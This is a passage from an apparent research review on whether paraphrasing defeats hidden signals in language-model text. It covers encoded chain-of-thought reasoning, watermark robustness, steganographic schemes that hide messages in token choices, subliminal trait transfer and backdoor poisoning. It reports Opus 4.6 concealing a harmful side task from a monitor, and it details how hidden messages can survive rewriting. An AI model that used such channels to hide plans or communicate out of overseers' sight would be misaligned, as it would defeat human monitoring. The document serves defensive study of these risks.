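The samples he published partly support this. Much of the paraphrased reasoning consists of stock phrases such as "Doing substitution" followed by an equation. In one sample, the original reasoning gets the right answer, then says "Actually, hang on" and checks it. The paraphrase replaces "Actually, hang on" with "This is wrong", which is false. The paraphraser changed much of the wording, and sometimes the meaning. But the equations, including the repeated checks, mostly stayed in the same order, so a message encoded in the choice of which steps to try or repeat could have survived.

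From looking at samples like these, Roger said he would be very surprised if paraphrasing had broken less than about 20% of any link between wording and reasoning. He used this figure to estimate the most that encoded reasoning could contribute. A simple formula shows what the estimate assumes:

gap = E × u × r + D

E is the accuracy a student would gain by learning the whole code, u is the share of that gain the student gets from the original transcripts, and r is the share of the code that the paraphraser removes. D is any accuracy lost because the paraphrases are damaged or harder to learn from. If the student learns the whole code (u = 1), the paraphraser removes a fifth of it (r = 0.2) and the paraphrases cause no other loss of accuracy (D = 0), then E is five times the gap, or about 7 points. Roger found this reassuring because reasoning as a whole was worth more than 50 points. He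 added that a gap of 5 points in a new model would worry him a great deal. By the same calculation, the code could then be worth 25 points.

The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. If the student learned only half of the code, the limit would be 14 points instead of 7. If standardised text were easier to learn from than the originals, D would be negative and could hide part of a real code's contribution. The formula also assumes that accuracy falls in proportion to the share of the code removed, but a code that repeats each bit several times could lose a fifth of its signals with no drop in accuracy.

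Multiplying the gap by five also multiplies the sampling error. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the gap would have a standard error of about 1.4 points. A true gap one standard error larger than the measured one would then double the limit to 14 points. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller because both students answered the same questions.

Roger also acknowledged that a small part of the visible reasoning might account for most of the 50-point gain. A code that added 7 points could then contain much more than a seventh of the reasoning.

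A developer could replace some of these guesses with measurements by planting a known code in a set of maths transcripts, running the usual paraphraser, and checking how much of the code remains. It could also train a base model on the coded transcripts to see whether 10,000 examples are enough to learn the code. Anwar and colleagues did something similar for loan summaries, but neither Roger's experiment nor the two system cards include such a check for maths. A planted code would not represent every code that a model might develop, but there would be little reason to trust a test that missed even a simple one.

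### Maths and tasks with something to hide

For maths, the results are moderately good evidence that the models don't rely heavily on codes in wording and layout. Tests on three models gave the same result, and the paraphraser in the two later tests copied less than the first one. If the models did rely heavily on such codes, the codes must have survived the paraphraser or been too hard for the students to learn in all three cases. Anwar and colleagues accept that mathematical reasoning may leave less room than loan summaries for hiding information in its meaning, but they note that even the choice of which approach to try first can be a signal.

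Maths is a sensible place to look for hidden reasoning because developers do a lot of reward training on it, and ordinary English may be an inefficient way to write calculations, so a model might benefit from a more compact code. Roger thought his results mostly ruled out the idea that mild length limits are enough to produce a lot of hidden reasoning. But the transcripts came from a model with a fairly generous limit, and he agreed that repeating the experiment with a tighter one would be interesting.

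The results are much weaker evidence about tasks in which a model has a reason to conceal its reasoning. A model has no incentive to hide its solution to a maths problem from a monitor, whereas Skaf and colleagues' models developed codes because training penalised certain words. Anthropic tried to avoid directly influencing Opus 4.6's reasoning during reward training, although a technical error let the reasoning affect the reward in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. Paraphrasing might give a different result for a model whose developer regularly penalised suspicious reasoning.

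Anwar and colleagues point out that the test, like their steganographic gap, detects only hidden information that helps with the chosen task. A hidden note to a later copy of the model, or a plan unrelated to the maths, would not change the score.

Models may also be able to conceal a plan without encoding it. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and told it to complete both without appearing suspicious to a weaker monitor. Opus 4.6's reasoning mentioned the side task in 26% of cases, compared with 74% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic suggests that the model either referred to the side task in a less suspicious way or did not mention it at all. Paraphrasing cannot expose a plan that the text never mentions, and it would preserve a readable but misleading justification.

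The same experiment offers some indirect evidence about codes. Opus 4.6 completed the side task undetected 18% of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning, and 46% when it could plan in private. A model with an effective code could have planned in its monitored reasoning almost as well as in private. The difference suggests that Opus 4.6 had no such code or did not use one.

A developer could try the paraphrase test on tasks like this by collecting transcripts in which the model succeeded undetected and comparing how well students learned to do the same. This would involve training models to deceive, and there might be no effect to measure. With extended reasoning switched off, Opus 4.6 still succeeded undetected 16% of the time, only 2 percentage points less than with it on. If reasoning adds so little to success, paraphrasing it can't reduce success by much, whether or not the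 reasoning contains a code.

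## Watermarks and other keyed signals in token choice

Training student models on original and paraphrased text can't reveal a watermark, because a watermark is meant for whoever holds the secret key and doesn't help a model solve problems.

### Counting green tokens

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) described the "red-green" scheme that much later work builds on. Before the model picks each token, the software uses the key and the previous token to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The split looks random to anyone without the key. The software then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model tends to pick a green one when several tokens would fit. Where only one token makes sense, such as "Obama" after "Barack", the increase makes almost no difference, so the text carries almost no watermark.

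To check a text, someone with the key recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. If the green list covers a share γ of the vocabulary, an unmarked text of T tokens should contain about γT of them. The z-score measures how far the actual count, G, is above that number, in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

One of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' examples has 36 tokens and a green list covering a quarter of the vocabulary. An unmarked text of that length would have about nine green tokens, but the example has 28, a z-score of about 7.3. A score that high would occur by chance in fewer than one in ten trillion unmarked texts.

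When the lists are equal in size, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens (about 150 English words) has about 100 green tokens (50%) and a z-score near zero. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' tests on a small model, marked passages of this length averaged 159.5 green tokens (80%), for a z-score of 8.4. They count a text as marked if its z-score is above 4, a threshold that wrongly flags about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. A 200-token passage needs at least 129 green tokens to exceed it.

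Suppose a rewriter without the key replaces a fraction f of the tokens, scattered at random. Each replacement is as likely to be red as green. It also changes the lists for the next token, whose colour becomes random too. A token therefore keeps its advantage only if both it and the token before it survive, and the average z-score falls to 8.4 × (1 − f)². Some schemes use one fixed list throughout, so only the token itself has to survive. Others set the list from the previous four tokens, so all five have to survive. If all three start from the same z-score, the averages are:

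| Tokens replaced | Fixed list | List set by previous token | List set by previous four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 10% | 7.6 | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 6.7 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 5.9 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 4.2 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| 70% | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

*Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2023) proves that a fixed list is twice as robust to edits as one that depends on the previous token. The first two columns are consistent with this: at 10% replacement, the z-score drops by 0.8 with a fixed list and by 1.6 with one that depends on the previous token. But a fixed list favours the same tokens everywhere, which should make it easier for an outsider to work out.

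Because real paraphrasers copy some phrases whole, more neighbouring tokens survive together than the table assumes. The z-score also grows with the square root of the number of tokens. With half the tokens replaced, the 200-token passage scores 2.1 in the middle column, but a passage of about 720 tokens would score 4. A rewriter that makes the mark undetectable in a short email may still leave it detectable in a long report.

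### Watermarks under full paraphrase

Early estimates of robustness assumed limited edits. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a strict version of their scheme that never uses red tokens, and an attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 of 1,000 tokens in the most damaging way. The z-score would still be about 6.3. They concluded that an attacker would have to change roughly a quarter of the tokens in a long text to remove the watermark. A full paraphrase can easily change more than that. In Roger and Greenblatt's tests the same year, less than 1 bit per answer survived paraphrasing in either of two watermark-based schemes.

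In newer tests, rewriting sentences made watermarks much harder to detect than swapping words did. In *VOW*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced 30% of the eligible words in marked texts with synonyms. Given enough tokens, four of the six schemes tested still identified more than 85% of the texts. When GPT-3.5 or the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna paraphrased the texts, none of the schemes remained reliably detectable. The team's own red-green scheme identified fewer than 10% of the paraphrased texts at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%.

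Some watermarks mark the meaning of each sentence instead of its tokens. The model writes several candidates for the next sentence, and the software keeps one whose meaning falls in a region that the key favours. A reworded sentence usually stays in the same region. *AliMark* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine watermarks of both kinds. The table shows how many marked texts the detector identified in one of its tests, with the threshold set to flag 5% of human-written texts. The Pegasus model paraphrased one sentence at a time, while GPT-3.5 rewrote the whole text.

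| Watermark | What it marks | No rewriting | Pegasus | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green | Tokens | 100% | 1.6% | 0% |
| SynthID, from Google | Tokens | 100% | 26.4% | 1.0% |
| SemStamp | Sentence meaning | 91.4% | 70.8% | 22.0% |
| AliMark | Sentence meaning | 100% | 95.6% | 66.6% |

Guessing would identify 5% of texts at this threshold, so the token-based marks were useless for detection after GPT-3.5's paraphrase. SemStamp lost most of its strength because GPT-3.5 often splits or merges sentences. SemStamp's favoured region depends on the previous sentence, so one split can spoil the mark in the next sentence too. AliMark follows a fixed secret sequence instead, and its detector tries possible splits and merges to find the best match. This robustness takes a lot of computation. The figures in the table come from generating 64 candidates for every sentence. With only eight, detection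 after GPT-3.5's paraphrase fell to 29.6%.

Paraphrasing was less effective in *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), where a mid-sized Qwen model's rewrites left a token-based mark detectable in 34.9% of texts from one model and 57.0% from another. The paraphrases scored 0.63 for similarity in meaning, on a scale from 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. Two separate answers to the same prompt scored only 0.13, so the paraphrases kept much of the content, though the score might not reflect a wrong figure.

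*Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports watermarks that were still detectable after three rounds of paraphrasing, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.87. AUC is the probability that a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Summarising a text and then expanding the summary weakened two of the three kinds of watermark more than paraphrasing did, reducing one to an AUC of 0.60, but the third still had an AUC of 0.89.

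A detector can have a high AUC and still miss most marked texts. In Li and colleagues' test with Pegasus, SynthID had an AUC of about 0.9 but identified only 26% of marked texts, because a detector has to keep false alarms rare. An AUC of 0.8 may be of little use for accusing one student of cheating, but it could still be useful to someone who can combine the scores of many texts from the same source.

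A defender without the key usually can't check whether paraphrasing has removed a watermark, because even an intact one can be hard to detect. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) looked for a watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says carries a version of SynthID. Ten versions of a published test that needs no key found nothing. A redesigned test found a shift in word choice, but the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance because the model had refused 44% of the requests, unevenly across the test conditions. An unmarked Qwen model showed a shift of about the same size. Later evidence favours a watermark, because a related Claude model developed a similar shift after Anthropic began marking it.

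### Text that follows the model's normal distribution

A red-green watermark changes the probabilities of tokens, which can lower the quality of the text. Luan and colleagues' scheme reduced a small model's accuracy on school mathematics from 81% to 78%. Perfectly secure steganography leaves the probabilities unchanged and uses the randomness in how the software picks tokens to hide a message.

Suppose a model gives four possible next words a probability of 25% each. The software would normally choose among them with two random bits. A sender can instead use two bits of an encrypted message, which look random to anyone without the key, so each word still appears a quarter of the time. The receiver runs the same model, sees which word came next and recovers the two bits.

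If the encrypted bits are truly random, the text has exactly the same distribution as the model's ordinary output, so no statistical test can tell them apart. Practical schemes use encryption whose output only looks random, so their designers claim the weaker kind of undetectability that Hopper and colleagues defined, against a warden with realistic computing power. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *STEAD*, trained three detectors on text from a scheme of this kind, and all three were wrong about half the time. The guarantee covers only comparison with the model's own output, so a warden who expects a person to be writing might still notice that a model wrote the text.

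A scheme can be impossible to detect and still be very easy to break. To read each token, the receiver has to recalculate the probabilities from all the text before it. If the warden changes one word, the probabilities after it change too, and the rest of the message becomes unreadable. A message can also fail when nobody has changed the text, because the receiver's software may divide it into different tokens than the sender's model did. For example, the model may write "anything" as two tokens, "any" and "thing", while the receiver's software reads it as one. In Qi and colleagues' tests, such mismatches left between 2% and 8% of messages unreadable with two existing schemes.

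Repeating the message does not solve the problem, because after an edit the receiver can no longer tell which bits the later tokens encode. Qi and colleagues repeated every bit 20 times in an existing scheme, then replaced 10% of the tokens and inserted and deleted a few more. The receiver recovered only 2.6% of the bits correctly. The same loss of position probably explains why none of the messages in Dimgba and Williams's token-probability code survived rewriting. Even a cautious rewriter works well against such schemes if it changes something near the beginning of every text.

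### What robustness costs

Qi and colleagues' scheme, STEAD, limits the damage by using a diffusion language model, which starts from a blank text and fills in several positions at each step, choosing each token independently of the others in that step. The sender puts the same bits in at least three of these positions. The receiver takes a majority vote and repairs any altered tokens before going on to the next step.

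The repetition uses up most of the capacity for hidden data, so STEAD carries only 33 to 84 bits per 1,000 tokens, about 1% of the randomness in the text. This is roughly 7 to 19 bits per kilobyte before any rewriting, well above Roger and Greenblatt's 3 bits per kilobyte after paraphrasing. When synonyms replaced 10% of the words, the receiver still got more than 80% of the bits right. Perfect recovery is guaranteed only if no more than about 0.3% of the tokens change, or one or two in a 512-token text. Qi and colleagues did not test full paraphrasing. The receiver looks for displaced tokens only near their original positions, so moving whole sentences would probably cause serious errors.

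Perry, Gupte and colleagues (2025) built two schemes in *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models*. The first gives each bit its own watermark key and marks the text with the keys of all the bits that are 1. No single token matters much, so the message survives small edits, but each key's mark needs a lot of text to be detected clearly. By their estimate, three bits take about 8,000 tokens with a weak mark. The required length grows with the square of the number of bits, so six bits would take about four times as much text, or somewhat more.

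The second scheme encodes each bit in the meaning of a stretch of text, much as sentence watermarks do. The sender generates the text, has another model convert its meaning into a list of numbers, and checks which bit those numbers stand for. If the bit is wrong, the sender tries again. Each bit took two to three attempts on average. The scheme needs about a hundredth as much text per bit as the first one, and a paraphrase close to the original meaning usually leaves the bit unchanged.

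| Scheme | Bits per 1,000 tokens | Synonym replacement | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues, one watermark key per bit | About 0.4 | Withstood changes to about 5% of the text | Withstood changes to about 5% of the text |
| STEAD | 33 to 84 | Over 80% of bits correct with 10% of words replaced | Not tested |
| Perry and colleagues, bits tied to meaning | About 100 times the first scheme | 95% recovery with half the blocks changed | Full recovery with up to half the blocks paraphrased |

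Perry and colleagues' results come from 12 texts for the first scheme and 20 for the second, each with a three-bit message. The 50% figure also means that half the blocks of text were left unchanged, whereas a defender would normally paraphrase everything. A separate test of the second scheme's method for reading bits came closer to this by paraphrasing all of 1,000 messages. The bit stayed the same in 77% to 92% of them, depending on the method and the kind of conversation. If errors are equally likely in both directions, each message still carries between 0.22 and 0.58 bits, so full paraphrasing weakens this channel considerably but does not close it.

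The second scheme may be easier to detect than its security proof suggests. The proof assumes that ordinary text is equally likely to stand for 0 or 1, so the sender should need two attempts per bit on average. One version needed 2.82, apparently because most of the model's text stood for the same bit value. A sender who forces an even split between 0s and 1s then produces text that differs slightly from the model's normal output, although a warden without the key might find the difference hard to detect.

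### Marks that the rewriter adds

A rewriter also makes many arbitrary choices, which can carry a new signal. For example, if the rewriter is a watermarked model, its paraphrases will normally carry its company's watermark in place of the one they removed.

In *Perturb Your Data*, Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) use paraphrases to mark data. Their method, SPECTRA, lets publishers check whether somebody has trained a model on their texts without permission. A large model writes ten paraphrases of each document. A second model, which was not trained on the document, scores the original and the paraphrases by how predictable their least likely tokens are. The publisher releases one paraphrase, usually one with a score close to the original's, and keeps the original private.

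Training on a text makes its surprising tokens more predictable to the model. To test a suspect model, the publisher checks whether the released paraphrases score better, relative to the private originals, than the second model's scores would predict. Shetty and colleagues trained a small model on 5 billion tokens of other text plus four marked collections, each less than 0.001% of the total. With 500 documents per collection, the probability of a result this strong if the model had not trained on the data was at most 2 in a trillion. For the same model before this training, this probability was never below 0.3%.

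How the publisher chooses the paraphrase affects how well the test works. When Shetty and colleagues chose at random, the test missed one collection and wrongly indicated that the model had been trained on another. When they always chose the paraphrase with the highest score, the test missed three of the four collections. The test also needs the suspect model's token probabilities, which companies often do not provide. The researchers tested it by further training an existing model on the marked data, not by training one from scratch.

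Evaluators who compared a sample of the paraphrases with the originals generally found that the paraphrases kept the meaning, so checking the content would not have revealed the mark. The publisher uses SPECTRA only to detect whether a model trained on the data, but a free choice among ten paraphrases could carry up to 3.3 bits per document. A developer who pays another company to paraphrase a dataset may therefore remove the original sender's signal and give that company the chance to add its own.

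## Traits passed on through training data

A dataset can carry a signal that nobody deliberately put there. For example, a student model trained only on lists of numbers generated by a teacher model that prefers owls comes to prefer owls too. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026.

### Owls, numbers and bad behaviour

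In the owl experiment, the teacher's preference came from a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request). *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than an untrained copy did.

Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the teacher wrote code or worked through maths problems. They also trained a teacher to behave badly in many situations, and it passed on this more worrying trait through number sequences, even after they removed numbers with negative associations.

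*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reproduced the owl result with GPT-4.1 and about 30,000 lists of numbers. It also prevented the student from acquiring a general preference for owls by mentioning owls in the system prompt during training. This method only helps a developer who already knows what the trait is.

The effect is often much smaller than 48 percentage points. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) trained five open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on number sequences from teacher models that favoured various animals. On average, the probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal rose by 3 points. It rose by 9 points in the largest Qwen model and did not rise in the smallest.

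### Why a shared base model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why reliable transfer requires a shared base model. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) put it in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, a small enough training step on the teacher's text, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

A simplified version of the argument takes a few lines. Suppose the base model has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + d, where d is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For a given prompt, a matrix J describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about Jd. The student starts at θ and takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. That step is ηJᵀJd, where η sets the size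 of the step, and its overlap with the teacher's own change is

d · ηJᵀJd = η|Jd|² ≥ 0

The overlap is a square, so it can't be negative, and the student's step never points away from the teacher. It is zero only if the trait makes no difference to the teacher's outputs on that prompt. Training on a prompt that asks for numbers can therefore move weights that also affect answers about owls. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, its matrix is different, so the overlap is no longer a square and can be positive or negative.

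The theorem covers a single small step, so it does not establish how far the student will move in practice or whether its favourite animal will change. It also assumes that the teacher's weights differ from the base model's. In most of the experiments described here, the teacher is the base model with a system prompt, so its weights are the same and the theorem does not apply directly.

Even so, the argument suggests that a student trained on text rewritten by another model would learn to imitate the rewriter. The teacher could still influence the student, but only to the extent that the rewriter's output depends on the teacher's text. If the rewriter has a trait of its own and shares the student's base model, the student may acquire that trait instead.

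### Telltale tokens and a single direction

Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to a small number of "divergence tokens", points in the text where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. An owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving one would usually continue a list of numbers in the same way, but occasionally one might write 7 where the other would write 3. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect disappears if the student's training skips these tokens.

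Schrodi and colleagues found that traits still transferred when they trained students only on tokens without accidental links between numbers and animals. This counts against an earlier explanation, that a model links some numbers to some animals by accident, so making the number more likely also makes the animal more likely.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues looked at what changes inside the student. A model represents each token it reads as a long list of internal values, called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of values that researchers add to the activations to push the model towards a behaviour, such as talking about cats. Blank and colleagues measured the average shift that the system prompt caused in the teacher's activations and the shift that training caused in the student's. The two shifts became closely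 aligned as training went on. In a student trained on numbers from a teacher with no preference, the similarity stayed at about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

They then tested whether this direction causes the effect. When they removed it from a cat-loving teacher's activations while the teacher wrote its numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. They also added it to a model that had not been prompted to love cats, and students trained on that model's numbers acquired the preference. In a trained student, undoing the shift along the learned direction removed more than half of the effect. A single direction therefore seems to account for most, though perhaps not all, of the transfer.

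The result also helps explain why some traits transfer and others don't. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals with a Qwen model. For four of them, including raccoons and frogs, adding the steering vector never made the model name the animal, and students did not learn those preferences from number sequences either. The vectors are also partly specific to each model. One taken from OLMo, another open model, made OLMo worse at predicting the numbers a Qwen teacher had written.

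The two accounts are compatible, because divergence tokens carry the signal in the text and the student learns the steering vector from that signal. Steering vectors also help with the gap in the theorem. If a system prompt acts much like a small fixed change inside the model, a prompted teacher is close to one with slightly different weights.

According to the first account, only a few tokens carry the signal, but finding them requires knowing what a teacher with a different preference would have written. Without that knowledge, a rewriter has to replace as much of the wording as it can.

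### When the effect disappears

Most of this research uses LoRA, a training method that saves computation by freezing a model's original weights and training a small set of extra ones. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was weak or absent with too few or too many extra weights, and that it disappeared when they trained the whole model. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with LoRA-style training, and only with training algorithms that adjust the step size for each weight. With plain gradient descent, very large updates to a small share of the weights obscured the signal.

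The system prompt used in testing also affects how often a trait appears. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt. When tested with the same prompt, the best student named the wolf 50% of the time, compared with 9% before training. With no system prompt, it named the wolf only 13% of the time. A rewriting experiment can therefore appear to succeed just because the system prompt in the test differs from the one in training.

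Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on a trait. This should reassure developers who train all of a model's weights, but the conclusion may not hold for commercial models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and models from the GPT-4.1 family using OpenAI's training service. OpenAI does not publish how that service works.

### Rewriting the prompts

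Each training example consists of a prompt and the teacher's answer. Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer weakened when the student saw paraphrased versions of the prompts that the teacher had answered, even though the answers themselves were unchanged. This fits with Nief and colleagues' tests, in which context was important. A token that reveals the teacher's preference after one prompt may reveal less after another.

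Yanagisawa and colleagues tried the same defence on worked solutions to school maths problems, with three animals for each of their five models. Students still acquired the preference in many of these cases. One possible reason is that a worked solution is longer than a list of ten numbers. Most of its tokens follow earlier parts of the solution, which stay the same when the prompt is rewritten, so a new prompt changes less of their context.

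Their own method, called liminal training, leaves the data alone and changes how the student learns from it. It adds a penalty for drifting away from the base model:

loss = error in predicting the teacher's text + λ × distance from the base model

The weight λ stays constant during the first pass through the data and then falls steadily to zero. On the maths solutions, this reduced the average rise in the animal's probability from 3.3 points to 0.9. Accuracy on maths problems rose by 22 points, compared with 23 under ordinary training. Results varied between models. The Llama model lost 7 points of its accuracy gain, and in the model with the strongest transfer, the animal's probability still rose by 4 points, down from 13. A penalty applied late in training worked less well than an early one, apparently because the student had already learned the trait.

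### Paraphrases by the biased teacher

Gisler and colleagues asked whether a model can pass on a preference just by rewording other people's sentences. They started with 1,000 sentences on topics unrelated to animals, such as how microscopes work. A copy of GPT-4.1 nano whose system prompt told it to love dolphins paraphrased each sentence many times, with strict instructions to preserve the meaning. Another model scored every paraphrase for accuracy from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or below. They also removed any containing words related to dolphins.

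The researchers then trained a second copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. They trained a third copy, the comparison student, on paraphrases written by a model with no system prompt. They repeated this with four other animals. For dolphins and eagles, they also used sentences that insulted the animal, such as ones calling dolphins vicious bullies. The table shows how much more often the student named the animal than the comparison student did.

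| Animal the teacher loved | Unrelated sentences | Sentences insulting the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
| Owl | +3.6 points (possibly chance) | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | Not tested |

Student models trained on thousands of insults about dolphins developed a stronger preference for dolphins, but only when a dolphin-loving model had worded the insults. The frequent mention of dolphins does not explain this, because when a model with no system prompt paraphrased the same insults, its student named the dolphin 34% of the time, close to the 32% before training.

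The paraphrases do not seem to have leaked the preference through their meaning. A second judge looked for softened insults, and the researchers confirmed seven, or 0.3% of the accepted dolphin paraphrases it had checked. The word "wave" appeared five times in the dolphin lover's paraphrases and once in the comparison set, a tiny difference across 10,000 examples. But no human checked the paraphrases systematically, so subtle differences in meaning remain possible. Blank and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models and found that a single direction again explained most of the transfer.

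This experiment tests whether a paraphrasing model can pass on its own traits, because the original sentences carried no hidden preference until the biased model reworded them. It shows that a faithful paraphrase can still carry a hidden preference. A developer who asks a model to paraphrase its own training data, or uses a close relative of the student model, could spread the paraphrasing model's traits even if the content passes every check.

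### Paraphrases by an unbiased model

For a defender, the critical case is a rewriter that lacks the teacher's trait. Direct tests of this case are scarce, partly because the standard dataset consists of lists of numbers, which cannot be paraphrased. A rewriter can either tidy the commas and spaces, which leaves the numbers unchanged, or write new numbers, which keeps nothing of the teacher's. Whether such a rewriter stops the trait from being passed on matters in practice when the teacher's text is worth keeping, as with solutions to hard problems.

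In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) ran the closest test of rewriting as a defence. They wanted a weaker, trusted student model to learn maths from stronger teachers that had hidden preferences for animals. Before training, the student itself rewrote the teachers' outputs. Without rewriting, the trained student named the teacher's animal 34% of the time.

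| What the rewriter paraphrased | Student names the teacher's animal | Student's maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 22% | 78% |
| Teacher's answers, in chunks | 11% | 73% |
| Teacher's answers, as a whole | 5% | 53% |

Giving the rewriter more freedom reduced both how much of the preference got through and how much maths the student learned. Rewriting whole answers instead of chunks reduced the preference by another 6 points but also lowered accuracy by 20 points. The remaining 5% may not be a leak, because a model with no hidden preference will also name that animal occasionally.

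When the student does the rewriting, the logic of the theorem implies that the text should pull it towards its existing behaviour and add no new trait. However, a weaker model may not follow the teacher's reasoning well enough to restate it, which probably explains much of the lost accuracy. In Roger's experiment with Claude models, described earlier, paraphrasing by a more capable model reduced the student's maths score by only about 1.4 points. But Roger did not test whether any trait passed to the student, and Prasanna and colleagues did not use an unrelated rewriter. Nobody has yet shown in a single experiment that a capable outside model can remove the trait and preserve the student's maths accuracy.

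Evidence about other kinds of signal is consistent with the idea that the effect of paraphrasing depends on where the signal lies. *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports that traces of a teacher's keyed watermark fade from its students as a paraphraser changes the training text more heavily. But Anwar and colleagues expect a new model to learn a signal carried by a text's meaning from paraphrases, just as it would from the originals.

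In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that a deliberately poisoned dataset kept much of its effect on students after another model had paraphrased every sample, which seems to count against using outside rewriters. Researchers disagree about what kind of signal survived. Students from different model families acquired the trait, which would be surprising if the signal were only a statistical quirk of one base model. Gisler and colleagues, discussing an earlier version of the work, say that associations with the target remained in the meaning of the text despite filtering. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models may learn similar links between a subject and subtle patterns of wording and framing, and that these would carry over from one family to another, but they leave open which features are responsible.

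If the signal lies in framing, such as which details an answer emphasises, its survival after paraphrasing is unsurprising. We can then infer little from it about ordinary subliminal learning, in which the signal depends on a shared base model and the content can be a list of numbers.

### Answers that several models agree on

A rewriter can also replace the teacher's answers with new ones, but it is difficult to do this without losing what made the data useful. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) propose a solution for developers who have datasets for the same task from several independent sources. They train one model on each dataset, then have the models jointly write a new answer to every prompt. A fresh student trains only on these new answers.

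The models write one token at a time, and the software combines their predictions. In the simplest version, each token's score is the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. Suppose the base model gives a word a probability of 10%, and training on one dataset raises this to 40% while training on another leaves it at 10%. The lowest value is 10%, so the increase disappears. Averaging would give 25% and keep half of the increase. A second version starts from the base model's probabilities and changes one only where all the models have shifted it in the same direction.

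Narang and colleagues tested the second version on subliminal learning with two datasets. Both taught the model to end its answers with a joke. One also contained number sequences from a teacher model that preferred pandas, and the other contained sequences from a teacher model that preferred eagles. The final student ended 86% of its answers with a joke, and its preference for the two animals was only 0.55 percentage points higher than the base model's. Mixing the two datasets, or averaging the two trained models, kept more of the unwanted preferences.

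In a more practical test, four models learned to classify users' requests, and some also trained on bad medical advice. Even when three of the four had trained on it, the student gave bad advice in no more than 5% of its medical answers, while its accuracy at classifying requests rose from 66% to at least 86%. The one model without the bad data blocked most of the bad advice because the rule requires all four models to agree.

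A strict rule can also block useful behaviour. In another test, where only three of four datasets taught the joke, the version based on the lowest probability never produced one. When the rule required agreement from only three models, 104 of 128 answers included a joke. But when Narang and colleagues applied this looser rule to the medical data, with three of the four models trained on bad advice, 36 of 80 answers were bad.

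The method depends on the sources being independent. If the same biased model generated all the datasets, the models would share its trait and the student would learn it. One supplier could also pose as several. As more companies buy training text written by a few leading models, independence may be hard to establish.

### Rewriting with harmless examples

*Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) tested rewriting on a related problem, harmful examples that an attacker plants in training data. Some of these examples installed a backdoor, which makes a model behave badly only when a trigger phrase appears. Others had no trigger and taught the model to comply with harmful requests.

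For each training example, their program searches a collection of harmless texts for the most similar ones. It gives these to the rewriter along with the original example and instructions to make the text safe. The harmless texts show the rewriter what an acceptable example on that subject looks like. The same 8-billion-parameter model did all the rewriting.

The table shows how often four small models gave harmful responses after training. The first column of results averages over five kinds of backdoor. The second column is for harmful examples without a trigger and averages the four models' scores on a standard set of harmful requests.

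| Rewriting before training | Backdoors | Harmful examples without a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 69.1% |
| Plain paraphrase | 41.0% | 61.9% |
| Safety instructions only | 40.2% | 59.8% |
| Safety instructions and harmless examples | 30.7% | 31.1% |

Plain paraphrasing did much better against backdoors than against the other attack, probably because a backdoor depends on particular words, which a paraphraser may change, while a faithful paraphrase of a harmful answer is still harmful. Only the rewriter with harmless examples had a large effect on both. It still left the models far from their original state, in which they complied with an average of 13% of the harmful requests.

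The method added fairly little time, increasing the total for rewriting, training and testing from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes in one timed case. When Halloran and Bhatt applied it to an ordinary training set, the four models' average scores on seven standard tests stayed the same or rose by up to 2.4 points. They also prove that harmless examples make a safe rewrite more likely than instructions alone do. The proof only compares the two methods, so it gives no estimate of how many harmful examples will get through.

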